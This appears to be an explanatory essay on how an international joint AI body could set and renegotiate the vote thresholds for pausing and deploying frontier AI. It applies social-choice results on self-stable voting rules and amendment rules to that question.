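# Self-stable voting rules and the renegotiation of AI pause and deployment thresholds after capability shifts

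## Pause thresholds, deployment thresholds and the rule for changing them

Researchers and governments have proposed international bodies to oversee or jointly build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of a given moment. In some proposals, member states would vote on the largest decisions, such as when to release a system. Such a body can make stopping easier than releasing by requiring fewer votes to stop. Members may readily agree to that while nobody knows who will be ahead. The difficulty comes later, when one member pulls ahead in AI, finds that the others can hold back a system it wants to use, and asks for new terms.

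A joint AI body is an organisation through which several states jointly decide whether to train, pause or deploy frontier AI. Its deployment threshold is the number or share of votes needed to start, resume or release a system, and its pause threshold is the number or share needed to stop training or use. The thresholds are asymmetric when the pause threshold is lower. A capability shift is a change in which members can build the strongest AI, or in how far ahead they are. States' relative positions affect the terms of a treaty even before it exists. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not join a pacing deal (an agreement on the speed of AI development) that leaves it permanently in second place.

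No joint frontier AI lab with such voting rules exists. The closest example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. It will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models, but Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its expected start as the second quarter of 2027, so it has no running system yet over which its founders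 could disagree.

Two other recent initiatives are less similar to this case. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that China describes it as a body for international cooperation and global governance. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These are capability thresholds, not voting thresholds. Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the US and China did not sign the September request, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India.

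The question of who could change the voting thresholds therefore has to be studied through draft proposals. One of the more concrete is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.) The draft requires two-thirds of the votes to deploy a model and a simple majority for everything outside a list of major decisions. Pausing is not on that list, so it would need only a simple majority. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the researchers describe most of this work as unfinished and say they do not currently plan to pursue it. They also explain that the core idea is to give countries other than the US real influence over only a few decisions.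 Under such a design, the other members' influence would depend mostly on the voting thresholds for those decisions. How a real body would behave can only be inferred from drafts like these, voting theory and older institutions.

### A body of ten members

Take a body of ten members with one vote each. Seven votes start, resume or release a system. Four votes pause it.

The seven-vote requirement is a supermajority rule, meaning it requires more than a simple majority. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* gives the example of treaties, which under the US Constitution need the approval of the President and two-thirds of the Senate. Every supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal. In the ten-member body, it takes four opponents to stop a deployment, because three would still leave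 seven supporters. With n members and a deployment threshold of D, the blocking minority is n − D + 1.

Here the blocking minority and the pause threshold are both four, because work can start or continue only while seven of the ten members support it. Four members can therefore prevent a launch by voting no, or stop a running system by calling a pause. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2004) defines a voting rule as a number s, where change wins if at least s voters want it and the status quo stands otherwise. The ten-member body fits this notation with s = 7, provided that "stopped" always counts as the status quo, even while a system is running.

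The usual reason for the asymmetry is that a wrong deployment may be irreversible, while members can lift an unnecessary pause, having lost time and whatever good the system would have done in the meantime. For example, once a body has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. Forethought also counts the chance to slow down during very fast progress among the main attractions of a joint project, and judges that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. The idea that graver questions call for larger majorities goes back at least to Rousseau.

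Taken alone, the four-vote pause is a submajority rule, under which a minority can change the status quo as well as defend it. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) collects existing examples. One-fifth of the legislators present in either house of the US Congress can force a roll-call vote, and four Supreme Court justices can put a case on the court's agenda. These are loose precedents at best, since nearly all of Vermeule's examples let a minority force a vote, a hearing or a disclosure, which is a much weaker power than halting work that a majority wants to continue.

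Vermeule also answers the standard objection that a later majority will simply reverse what the minority did. His simplest answer is to reserve submajority rules for decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, such as releasing information to the public. That does not help here, because a pause, unlike a deployment, is reversible. A pause called by four members holds only if the threshold for resuming is high enough.

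### When the two thresholds fit together

A short calculation shows how high the thresholds need to be. Let P be the pause threshold and D the threshold for deploying or resuming. Suppose that all n members vote, that those who want the system running vote for resuming and against pausing, and that the rest do the opposite. If k members want it running, a motion to resume passes when k ≥ D, and a motion to pause passes when n − k ≥ P, or equivalently k ≤ n − P.

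- If P + D is n or less, at least one value of k satisfies both conditions. The same division of opinion can then pass both motions, and the body can cycle between them.
- If P + D is exactly n + 1, the pause motion passes for every k below D and the motion to resume for every k from D upwards. Each division of opinion gives one outcome.
- If P + D is more than n + 1, there are P + D − n − 1 values of k for which neither motion passes, and things stay as they are.

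For ten members, three pairs of thresholds give these results:

| Members who want the system running | Pause 4, resume 7 | Pause 4, resume 6 | Pause 6, resume 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| 5 | stopped | stopped | stays as it was |
| 6 | stopped | both motions pass | stays as it was |
| 7 or more | running | running | running |

If four votes can pause the system and six can resume it, six members who want it running and four who don't can keep reversing each other. The four pause it, the six resume it the next day, and the four pause it again, without anyone changing their mind. A compulsory waiting period after each pause would slow this down, in line with Vermeule's observation that other rules can protect a minority's decision. But it would not settle the disagreement, and whether the system ran on a given day would depend on whether a waiting period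 was in force.

With thresholds of 6 and 7, by contrast, a running system keeps running and a stopped one stays stopped when five or six members want it running. Some designers may want this because it makes reversals less frequent, but it favours whichever side prefers the system's current state. Forethought's draft has the same effect if it does treat a pause as an ordinary decision. Members with 40 per cent of the votes could then block a launch but could not pause the same system a week after launch.

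The thresholds of 4 and 7 fit together exactly only if every member votes. Suppose six members want the system running, three want it stopped and one abstains. The motion to pause fails with three votes and the motion to resume fails with six, so a running system continues with only six supporters. To keep the seven-vote requirement, the members would have to write the rule as a permission that lapses unless seven of them support it, so that an abstention has the same effect as a vote to stop.

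### The ordinary rule and the amendment rule

The numbers 4 and 7 don't determine how many votes it takes to change them. Barbera and Jackson therefore distinguish the ordinary rule, s, which is the number of votes needed for change in everyday decisions, from the amendment rule, S, which is the number needed to change s. They call the pair (s, S) a constitution and ask which constitutions are self-stable, meaning that no alternative would defeat them in a vote held under their own procedure.

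Their example from California shows how much can depend on the second number. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures there needed approval from two-thirds of those voting. Ballot propositions needed only half, and a proposition could change the two-thirds requirement. In 2000 Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent. The proposition passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, too little to approve a school bond under either the old requirement or the new one. Barbera and Jackson call the arrangement inherently unstable. They contrast it with a clause in the draft European Union constitution that would have let the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision.

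If the ten-member body can amend its rules with six votes, any six members who agree can deploy any system by first lowering the deployment threshold to 6 and raising the pause threshold to 5, then voting to deploy it. If amendment takes nine votes, any two members can keep the original thresholds in force.

### Four routes to a new threshold

Renegotiation is any reopening of agreed terms, and a vote under the amendment rule is only one form of it. A leading member that wants easier deployment can seek an amendment, a new interpretation of the existing text or a new treaty, or it can leave.

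Amendment is the most visible route, since the members vote on a changed text, but it is easy to get wrong because the two thresholds have to move together. If the members cut the deployment threshold from 7 to 6 and leave the pause threshold at 4, the result is the cycling case, and the leading member gains the right to start systems that four others can stop at once. To keep one outcome for every division of opinion, they must also raise the pause threshold to 5, so a request for even a small cut in the deployment threshold is also a request to make pausing harder.

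Reinterpretation changes what a rule means in practice without changing its text. The US Senate formally passes bills by majority vote, but senators can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote. Ending the debate takes 60 of 100 votes, so Barbera and Jackson treat 60 as the effective threshold. Procedures for changing rules can shift in the same way. Bloom and Tebbe point out in *Countersupermajoritarianism* that a method of constitutional change the founders never addressed can become established practice. In a joint AI body, the word "deployment" is the most likely target for reinterpretation. A leading member could argue that running a model inside its own laboratories does not count, and the seven-vote rule would then cover much less than its drafters intended. Some texts are designed to allow such changes in practice. Forethought's draft, for example, requires approval for training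 runs above a set amount of computation but lets the organisation vary that amount over time.

Replacement means that some or all members negotiate a new treaty with different thresholds and let the old one lapse. The old amendment rule does not govern those negotiations, so a blocking minority under the first treaty may have no veto over the second. Drafters can also schedule a replacement in advance. Forethought's draft is explicitly interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Members would then bargain over permanent thresholds soon after the largest capability shift anticipated in the draft.

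A member can exit without anyone's agreement. It can withdraw formally, or it can stay and stop complying, as in the case Forethought worries about, where the US takes full control of the project's data centres once AGI exists. The thresholds then still bind the other members but no longer govern the strongest system. A credible threat to leave may achieve as much, because members that would otherwise vote down a lower deployment threshold may accept it to keep the leader in the body. The change then passes as an ordinary amendment.

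## Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

A member that wants to lower the deployment threshold by amendment needs enough votes under the current rules. Whether it can get them depends on which threshold each of the other members would prefer. Barbera and Jackson modeled those preferences. In the simplest version of their model, changing the number of votes required for ordinary decisions takes that same number of votes. In the ten-member body, it would take seven votes to start a system and seven to change that threshold.

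### The model

In each decision, n voters choose between the status quo, a (the system stays off), and a change, b (the system runs). The change needs s votes to win.

When the voters choose s, they don't know which proposals will come up. Voter i knows only the probability, p_i, that he or she will later favour b, and the voters' positions are independent. A voter gets 1 if the alternative he or she favours wins and 0 if it loses, so expected utility is the probability of being on the winning side.

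Let P_i(k) be the probability that exactly k of the other n − 1 voters favour the change. If voter i favours it too, b wins when at least s − 1 of the others do. If voter i opposes it, a wins when at most s − 1 of the others favour b. Hence

U_i(s) = p_i × [P_i(s − 1) + P_i(s) + … + P_i(n − 1)] + (1 − p_i) × [P_i(0) + P_i(1) + … + P_i(s − 1)].

A rule s is self-stable if, for every other rule s′, fewer than s voters have U_i(s′) > U_i(s). Indifferent voters count in favour of the existing rule.

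Barbera and Jackson conclude that a vote on the rule can only make a difference while voters are still unsure which side they will be on in future proposals. Suppose the ten members already know their positions on a particular system, and six want it running and four don't. The six would like to cut the threshold from seven to six, but that also takes seven votes, and the four will refuse. If seven members wanted the system, they could start it without an amendment. So in a body with a single rule, a leading member can't call for an amendment to reverse a vote it has already lost on a release. It needs partners who expect the new threshold to benefit them in later decisions.

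### Which threshold a member wants

Raising the rule from s − 1 to s changes the outcome in only one case, when exactly s − 1 voters favour the change. The old rule lets it through and the new one does not. Voter i gains from the higher rule if he or she is among the opponents in that case, and loses if he or she is among the s − 1 supporters:

U_i(s) − U_i(s − 1) = (1 − p_i) × P_i(s − 1) − p_i × P_i(s − 2).

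A voter can therefore choose a threshold by taking each possible number of supporters, k, in turn and asking: if exactly k of us favour a change, am I more likely to be one of the k or one of the others? If the answer is "one of the others", the voter wants k votes to be too few. If it is "one of the k", the voter wants k votes to be enough. The voter's favourite threshold, which Barbera and Jackson call the peak, is the smallest k for which the second answer applies. (If the chances are exactly equal at some k, the voter is indifferent between k and k + 1.)

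As the number of supporters k rises, any given voter is more likely to be one of them. The answer therefore switches once, from "one of the others" to "one of the k". Each extra vote in the threshold makes the voter better off up to that point and worse off beyond it, so the voter's preferences are single-peaked. Barbera and Jackson credit the result to Badger, who proved it in 1972.

This result depends on voters' positions being independent. Barbera and Jackson note that some kinds of correlation would break the steady rise in a voter's chance of being among the supporters as their number grows. In a joint AI body, a member might grow more suspicious of a release the more its rivals wanted it. That member could be less likely to be among the supporters when there are eight than when there are five, and its preferences over voting rules might then have several peaks.

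Members who are more likely to favour change want lower thresholds. If p_j is greater than p_i, then for any number of supporters short of everyone, voter j is more likely than voter i to be one of them, so j's switch comes at the same k or earlier. When the rule rises from s − 1 to s, voter i's gain exceeds voter j's by 2(p_j − p_i) times the probability that exactly s − 2 of the remaining n − 2 voters favour the change, which can't be negative. So when two voters both prefer one threshold to another, every voter whose p lies between theirs does too.

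Barbera and Jackson propose a test of this prediction but do not carry it out. If the prediction holds, senators who often vote for new bills should also oppose raising the requirement for ending debate in the US Senate from 60 per cent to two-thirds.

How easy a voter wants change to be depends on how their p compares with everyone else's. In an earlier draft, Barbera and Jackson describe a voter who rarely supports change, but does so much more often than anyone else. Whenever a change has any supporters, this voter is the most likely to be among them, and so wants change to be easy.

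### Four cautious voters and six eager ones

Their first example has ten voters. Four are cautious and favour a change with probability 0.01. Six are eager and favour it with probability 0.99.

If exactly three voters favour a change, all three are almost certainly among the six eager voters, so each eager voter's chance of being one of them is close to three in six. It is slightly below one-half, about 0.49995, because one of the three could be a cautious voter. With four supporters, the chance is close to four in six, so the eager voters' peak is 4. If seven voters favour a change, they are most likely the six eager voters and one of the four cautious voters, so each cautious voter's chance of being a supporter is about one in four. With eight supporters, that chance is just above one-half, at 0.5001, so the cautious voters' peak is 8.

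The two peaks decide what happens under each rule:

| Rule in force | Who would vote to change it | Votes they have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | all ten, to raise it to 4 | 10 | rises |
| 4 | the cautious four, to raise it | 4 | rises |
| 5 or 6 | the eager six, to lower it to 4 | 6 | falls |
| 7 | the eager six to lower it, or the cautious four to raise it to 8 | 6 or 4 | stays |
| 8 | the eager six, to lower it | 6 | stays |
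| 9 or 10 | all ten, to lower it to 8 | 10 | falls |

The self-stable rules are 7 and 8. A body with these members would keep a seven-vote deployment threshold even though six of the ten want a lower one and the other four want a higher one, because changing it takes seven votes.

That is a narrow margin. If one of the cautious four became eager, there would be seven eager voters. By the same calculation, their peak would be 4 and the peak of the remaining three would be 9. The seven could then cut the threshold from 7 to 4, and the other three could not raise it again, because changing a four-vote rule takes four votes. A founding threshold of 8 would have remained self-stable in the new body.

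The starting threshold can affect which rule a body ends up with, even when nobody changes their mind. In another of the paper's examples, with five cautious voters and eleven eager ones, the self-stable rules are 6, 12, 13 and 14. If the body starts with a threshold of 11, the eager voters can cut it to 6, but if it starts with 12, it keeps 12.

Self-stability also takes only the next vote into account, which could mislead, as the first example shows. Suppose the ten voters start with a threshold of 6. The eager six cut it to 4, their favourite, but four votes are then enough to change the rule, and the cautious four raise it to 8, leaving the six with a higher threshold than they started with. If the six had foreseen this, they would have stopped at 5, where the other four are one vote short. Gafni (2025) models voters with such foresight in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*.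 In bodies of four and five members, where vote weights can change as well as thresholds, he finds rules that survive even though a coalition large enough to replace them would gain from the first change, because voters fear the change that would follow.

### Five voters and no stable rule

Some bodies have no self-stable rule at all. In the paper's second example, voters 1, 2 and 3 favour change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. The table gives each voter's chance of being among the supporters when there are exactly k of them, calculated from those probabilities:

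| Supporters (k) | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The peaks are where each column first passes one-half: 2 for the first three voters, 3 for voter 4 and 4 for voter 5. Under a rule of 5, all five voters prefer 4. Under 4, voters 1 to 4 prefer 3, and four votes are enough. Under 3, voters 1 to 3 prefer 2, and three votes are enough. Under 2, voters 4 and 5 prefer 3, and two votes are enough. (The working paper lists voters 3 and 4 at this step, but voter 3 already prefers 2.) Under 1, everyone wants a higher rule. The threshold can alternate between 2 and 3 indefinitely without anyone changing their views.

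The problem comes from the rule of 2, which lets a minority of the five change things. Barbera and Jackson are wary of thresholds below a simple majority in any case, because two halves of a body can then keep reversing each other, as the members do when four votes pause a system and six resume it. They allow an exception for decisions that nobody can undo, such as a declaration of war. A body that rules out thresholds below a simple majority always has at least one self-stable rule, the median of its members' favourites among the remaining thresholds. In the five-voter case, voters 1 to 3 would then settle for 3, voter 4 wants 3 anyway, and voter 5 can't raise it alone.

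### Why shared caution does not support a supermajority

If all voters have the same p and exactly k of the n favour a change, each voter has a k/n chance of being one of the k, whatever the value of p. That chance reaches one-half when k is half of n. Theorem 1 in the paper follows from this. With an odd number of identical voters, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. With an even number, voters are indifferent between simple majority and a rule requiring one vote fewer, and both are self-stable. With ten voters, these rules require 6 and 5 votes.

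In the model, ten members who each oppose 99 proposals out of 100 want the same threshold as ten enthusiasts, though one might expect them to want a higher one. A low p makes it very unlikely that six of the ten will favour the same release. But if six do, each member has a 60 per cent chance of being one of them and a 40 per cent chance of being an opponent. All ten would therefore vote to replace a threshold of 7 with one of 6.

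Theorem 1 implies that a shared desire to be careful does not give the founders of a joint AI body a reason to require seven votes out of ten, as long as a wrong release is no worse for them than a missed one. Careful members already express their caution when they vote on each release, so a higher threshold adds nothing they want. If a wrong release is worse for them than a missed one, they may all prefer a supermajority.

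The theorem does not depend much on voters being independent. Members of a real body would read the same safety evaluations, so their views would probably move together. If this affects all of them alike, each still has a k/n chance of being among k supporters, so the preference for simple majority remains.

The strength of that preference depends on p. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 raises each member's chance of being on the winning side by one-fifth of the probability that exactly six members favour a release. If p is 0.5, the gain is about 0.04. If p is 0.1, it is about 0.00003, and if p is 0.01, it is about four in a hundred billion. Under the definition of self-stability, any strict preference counts, however small. But ten very cautious members would have almost no reason to reopen a treaty for such a small gain, so a seven-vote rule could last among them through indifference alone.

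Differences between members can make a supermajority self-stable, as the first example showed, but they can't make it everyone's favourite. Under simple majority, the larger group always wins, so the rule maximises the sum of the voters' chances of winning. Any higher threshold must therefore leave at least one voter worse off than simple majority would. In a ten-member body that fits the model, at least one member will always prefer a threshold of 6 or lower to a threshold of 7.

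### Bodies that are sure to have a stable rule

Theorem 2 describes when a self-stable rule exists in less uniform bodies. It has four parts.

If the median of the voters' peaks is at least a simple majority, that median is self-stable. Changing it takes the votes of more than half of the voters, but at most half want a lower threshold and at most half want a higher one.

The second part of the theorem says that if a body has no self-stable rule, its mirror image, in which every p_i becomes 1 − p_i, has one. This change is like swapping a and b, and it moves each peak from ŝ to n − ŝ + 1. Without a self-stable rule, the median peak must lie below a simple majority, and the swap raises it enough for the first part of the theorem to apply. In the mirror image of the five-voter example, the peaks are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a rule of 4 is self-stable because only voters 4 and 5 want to leave it.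 Voters 1 to 3 favour change half the time in both bodies, but they want a threshold of 2 when voters 4 and 5 are warier of change than they are, and 4 when those two are keener on it. Barbera and Jackson infer that fewer than half of all possible bodies, in terms of the p's, lack a self-stable rule.

The third part is that a body with only two types of voters always has a self-stable rule. Either group could defeat the other's favourite threshold only if it had at least that many members. If no rule were stable, both groups would have to be large enough to do this, and the proof shows that they can't both be. When exactly k voters favour a change, the expected numbers of supporters in the two groups must add up to k. A high chance of being a supporter in one group therefore means a low chance in the other, which keeps the two favourite thresholds too far apart for both to be defeated. In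 the ten-voter example, the six eager voters are too few to defeat a threshold of 8.

Simple majority is self-stable in a symmetric body, where each voter with probability p is matched by another with probability 1 − p. For example, a body with five members at 0.01 and five at 0.99 would keep a threshold of 6, because five would want it lower and five higher, and neither group has the six votes needed to change it.

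A joint AI body with a few leaders, a few close followers and many members that mainly want access would have at least three types of member. Theorem 2 guarantees such a body a self-stable rule only if the median of its members' favourite voting rules is a simple majority or more, or if its members pair off symmetrically. The more common remedy is to use a separate voting rule for amendments.

### Koray's dictatorship result

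An earlier theorem seems to point to a much bleaker conclusion. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, studied voters who use a rule to choose among rules. The voters know one another's rankings of the alternatives, so they can work out what each available rule would choose, and they rank the rules by those outcomes. A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself when the voters apply it to their rankings of the rules. It is universally self-selective if it does so for every possible set of preferences and against every finite list of rival rules.

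Koray considered rules that are neutral, meaning they treat all alternatives alike, and unanimous, meaning an alternative wins if everyone ranks it first. He proved that such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning one fixed voter's first choice always wins.

Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example of a familiar rule that does not survive a vote on itself. Voters 1 and 2 rank five alternatives a, b, c, d, e, and voter 3 ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, and so on down to zero for its last. Alternative b wins with nine points, and a has eight. If voter 1 were dictator, a would win. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer voter 1's dictatorship to the Borda rule, while voter 3 prefers the Borda rule. When the three voters use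 the Borda rule to choose between these two options, it is the same as a majority vote, and the dictatorship wins by two to one.

Koray's theorem and Theorem 1 don't conflict, because they test rules differently. A self-stable rule only has to avoid defeat, and it has the advantage of being the status quo. In the ten-voter example, a threshold of seven votes survives even though six voters oppose it. Every supermajority rule gives the status quo this advantage, whereas Koray's neutral rules can't give it to any option. Gafni therefore drops neutrality in his work on constitutions, arguing that it is natural to treat the status quo differently from a proposal when the question is whether to replace an institution.

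The rivals also differ. In Barbera and Jackson's model, a threshold competes only with other thresholds, all of which count every vote equally, so dictatorship is never an option. Koray's rules compete with every conceivable neutral rule, and Koray and Slinko themselves think this makes the test too strong to be useful, since it includes rules that no society would contemplate. They show that a milder test lets little more through. If the rivals include only rules that never choose an outcome when another would be better for everyone, the only rules that can pass are dictatorship and a rule that picks, from the outcomes this condition allows, the one that a particular voter likes least. Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, relaxed the test differently, asking only that each rule in a family choose some member of the family. Apart from the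 family of all neutral rules, the only families that pass consist entirely of dictatorships and anti-dictatorships, in which one voter's last choice always wins.

Barbera and Jackson mention a third difference, which is that their voters choose between two uncertain alternatives, while Koray's choose among three or more known ones. This difference seems to matter less, since Gafni reports that later work extended Koray's conclusion to two alternatives.

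### When members can also vote on who votes

These results depend heavily on the restriction to equal votes. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that many international bodies don't fit this restriction, and mention the weighted votes in the Council of the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Gafni keeps their way of measuring utility but lets voters propose rules that give some of them more power than others. He considers identical voters who favour change half the time. By Theorem 1, simple majority is self-stable in such a body when votes are equal. Gafni finds that only dictatorship is self-stable if indifferent voters may vote either way and the voters can choose any rule under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes always prevail.

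The ten-member body shows why equal votes are hard to keep once members can amend them. If each member favours a release with probability 1/2, a member ends up on the winning side 58 per cent of the time under the seven-vote rule. Cutting the threshold to six would raise this to 62 per cent. But any seven members have just enough votes to remove the other three members' votes and decide by simple majority among themselves, and each of the seven would then win 66 per cent of the time.

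Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, found that very few weighted rules are self-stable. Gafni reaches the same small class by a different argument, in which indifferent voters side with the existing rule. In these rules, either one member decides alone, any two of a fixed three decide, or one member holds a veto and needs one partner from a given group. A rule requiring seven of ten equal votes is not in that class. If a founding treaty protected the deployment threshold but let an ordinary vote change the distribution of votes, seven members could exclude the three most likely to oppose them.

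## Adding a separate rule for amendments

A body that wants to stop seven members from rewriting its rules can require more votes for an amendment than for a release. Barbera and Jackson write a constitution as (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and S is the number needed to change the rules. They describe the US Senate as close to (60, 67), because its effective threshold is 60 votes and changing its rules takes 67.

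A constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than S voters have U_i(s′) > U_i(s). Voters compare ordinary rules as before, but changing the rule now takes S votes. The definition holds S fixed, although most real constitutions also allow amendments to the amendment rule.

### What goes wrong with a single rule

Barbera and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same vote threshold for ordinary business and for amendments, because many bodies then have no self-stable rule. A low threshold that makes decisions easy also makes the rule itself easy to change. The five voters whose threshold alternated between 2 and 3 had this problem.

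A separate rule for amendments ends the cycle. If an amendment needs three votes, a rule of 2 lasts because only two voters would rather have a rule of 3. If an amendment needs four votes, a rule of 3 also lasts because only three voters want to lower it.

### Two constitutions that last in every body

Theorem 4 in the paper identifies two kinds of constitution that are self-stable whatever the voters' probabilities of favouring change.

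The first requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments. No other threshold can be better for every voter than a simple majority, so at least one voter will refuse to replace it.

The second constitution combines the median of the voters' favourite thresholds with any amendment rule that requires at least a simple majority. As with a single rule, the voters who want a higher threshold are too few to change it, and so are those who want a lower one. Barbera and Jackson point out that this constitution has to be chosen to suit the preferences of a particular body. If opinions change, the threshold the founders chose may no longer be the median. The first constitution is the same for every body of a given size.

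The only other combination that is safe in every body is simple majority with an amendment rule one vote short of unanimity, and only when the number of voters is odd. With an even number, it can fail. Suppose nine of ten members almost always favour change and the tenth almost never does. If exactly five members support a release, they are almost certainly five of the nine, so each of the nine has about a 56 per cent chance of being among them. All nine therefore want five votes to be enough, and if nine votes can amend the rules, they will lower the threshold from six to five.

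A seven-vote deployment threshold has no such guarantee under any amendment rule. Ten identical members would all prefer a threshold of 6, if only slightly, so they would lower it even if amendments had to be unanimous. Disagreement can protect the threshold, because an attempt to lower it fails if at least n − S + 1 members, the blocking minority for amendments, have a favourite threshold of 7 or more. That minority is one member if amendments must be unanimous, two if they need nine votes, and four if they need seven.

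The body with four cautious and six eager members has exactly four. The cautious members' favourite threshold is 8 and the eager members' is 4, which gives these results:

| Votes needed to amend (S) | Ordinary thresholds that last |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | none |
| 5 or 6 | 4 |
| 7 to 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 |

With a single rule, only thresholds of 7 and 8 votes lasted in this body. A separate amendment rule of seven or more votes preserves any threshold the founders chose between 4 and 8, including ones much lower than the cautious members want.

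An amendment rule of six is worse for the four cautious members than having no separate rule. Under a single rule of six, if the eager members cut the rule to four, the cautious four could reverse the cut with their own votes. A separate amendment rule of six prevents this because they would need two more votes.

### Simple majority with two-thirds amendment

Many constitutions require a simple majority for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds majority for amendments. Barbera and Jackson's Theorem 5 gives a condition under which this arrangement lasts. Suppose a body with an even number of members, n, splits exactly in half over a proposal. Members who are at least as likely to be among the supporters as among the opponents might vote to lower the threshold from a simple majority to half, and the others might vote to raise it. If an amendment needs S votes, the constitution is self-stable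 if the first group has fewer than S members and more than n − S, since neither group can then amend the rule alone.

The paper also states the condition in terms of each member's odds of favouring change, p/(1 − p). If amendments need a two-thirds majority, at least one-third but no more than two-thirds of the members must have odds above a weighted average of the other members' odds. Opinion therefore can't be too skewed, and a body in which a few members are much more cautious than a large, fairly uniform majority is likely to fail the test.

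The paper's 16-member body, with five cautious members and 11 eager ones, does fail it. A simple majority is nine votes, and two-thirds, rounded up, is 11. If exactly eight members support a proposal, all eight are almost certainly eager, so each eager member has about a 73 per cent chance of being one of them. All 11 eager members want a threshold below 9, and they have exactly enough votes to amend it. They can cut it to 6, the threshold they most prefer, and the five cautious members, who prefer 14, can't reverse the change.

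If amendments took 12 votes instead, simple majority would last, as would every other threshold from 6 to 14, because the eager members would be one vote short of lowering any of them. If amendments took 11 votes, only a threshold of 6 would last. In a body with two types of member, the fraction in the amendment clause therefore matters less than whether the larger group can reach it. If a joint AI body chose two-thirds because it is a familiar number, one new member or one change of government could give the larger group enough votes to amend the threshold.

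### The easiest way to change a threshold

California's school bonds had the constitution (2/3, 1/2) until Proposition 39 lowered the bond threshold to 55 per cent. Theorem 4 helps to explain why two-thirds was vulnerable, since an amendment rule of one-half reliably protects only the median voter's favourite threshold. More than half of the voters preferred 55 per cent to two-thirds, so two-thirds could not have been the median voter's favourite. The new threshold was no better protected, because another ballot measure could change it by simple majority.

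The Californian arrangement has a further weakness. With two rules, a vote on the threshold can change the outcome once voters already know where they stand on a particular proposal. Barbera and Jackson showed that this can't happen with a single rule.

- If k is less than s, the supporters have lost, but they can lower the threshold and win if k is at least S. This is possible only when S is smaller than s.
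- If k is at least s, the opponents have lost, but they can raise the threshold above k if n − k is at least S. This is possible only when S is no larger than n − s.

To rule out both manoeuvres, S must be at least as large as both the deployment threshold, s, and the matching pause threshold, n − s + 1. In the ten-member body that deploys with seven votes and pauses with four, amendments must therefore require at least seven votes.

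Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Stable constitutions*, compared votes on the rules when members know only their own preferences with votes when everyone's preferences are public. They found that the same constitutions are stable in both cases, provided every member has an equal vote, so members can't protect a threshold by keeping their positions on a release secret. Kim (2023), in *On the (Robust) Ex-post Stability of Constitutions*, compares the public case with Barbera and Jackson's version, in which members vote before they know their own preferences.

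A constitution can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. In the body with four cautious and six eager members, (4, 6) is self-stable while members are uncertain about future proposals. But if six members later oppose a release that the other four support, the six can raise the threshold and then defeat the release. In a body of ten identical members with the constitution (7, 7), nobody can use an amendment to reverse a particular result. Yet before the proposals are known, all ten would slightly prefer a threshold of 6, so (7, 7) is not self-stable.

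A threshold is therefore only as strong as the easiest procedure that can change it or make it irrelevant. Suppose a treaty requires nine votes to amend the deployment threshold but only six to amend the pause threshold. Six members could leave the deployment threshold at seven and raise the pause threshold from four to ten. Any system that once received seven votes could then run until all ten members agreed to stop it.

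Ordinary decisions can have a similar effect without any amendment. Gafni is sceptical of two-level constitutions because, unless the drafters prevent it, the ordinary rule also covers budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls those can make the higher rule ineffective. Forethought's draft protects only a list of major decisions. If a treaty did the same and its list left out funding for safety evaluations or the choice of a laboratory's director, a simple majority could weaken the minority's position before the protected vote on deployment.

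### Unequal votes

Much of the later work drops the assumption that every member has one equal vote. Barbera and Jackson credit a 2002 paper by Sosnowska with the first extension to weighted votes and take its early results as a sign that the problem is hard. Azrieli and Kim later found that almost every stable weighted rule gives at least one member a veto.

Gafni applies a more demanding test to two-level constitutions with weighted votes. A constitution passes only if it would survive whatever the members jointly expect about future proposals, including expectations in which some members always vote together. If amendments must be unanimous, an ordinary rule passes exactly when no such expectation would make every member prefer the same alternative. In bodies with an odd number of members, simple majority passes. For those bodies, the first half of Theorem 4 therefore holds even when members'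 positions are not independent.

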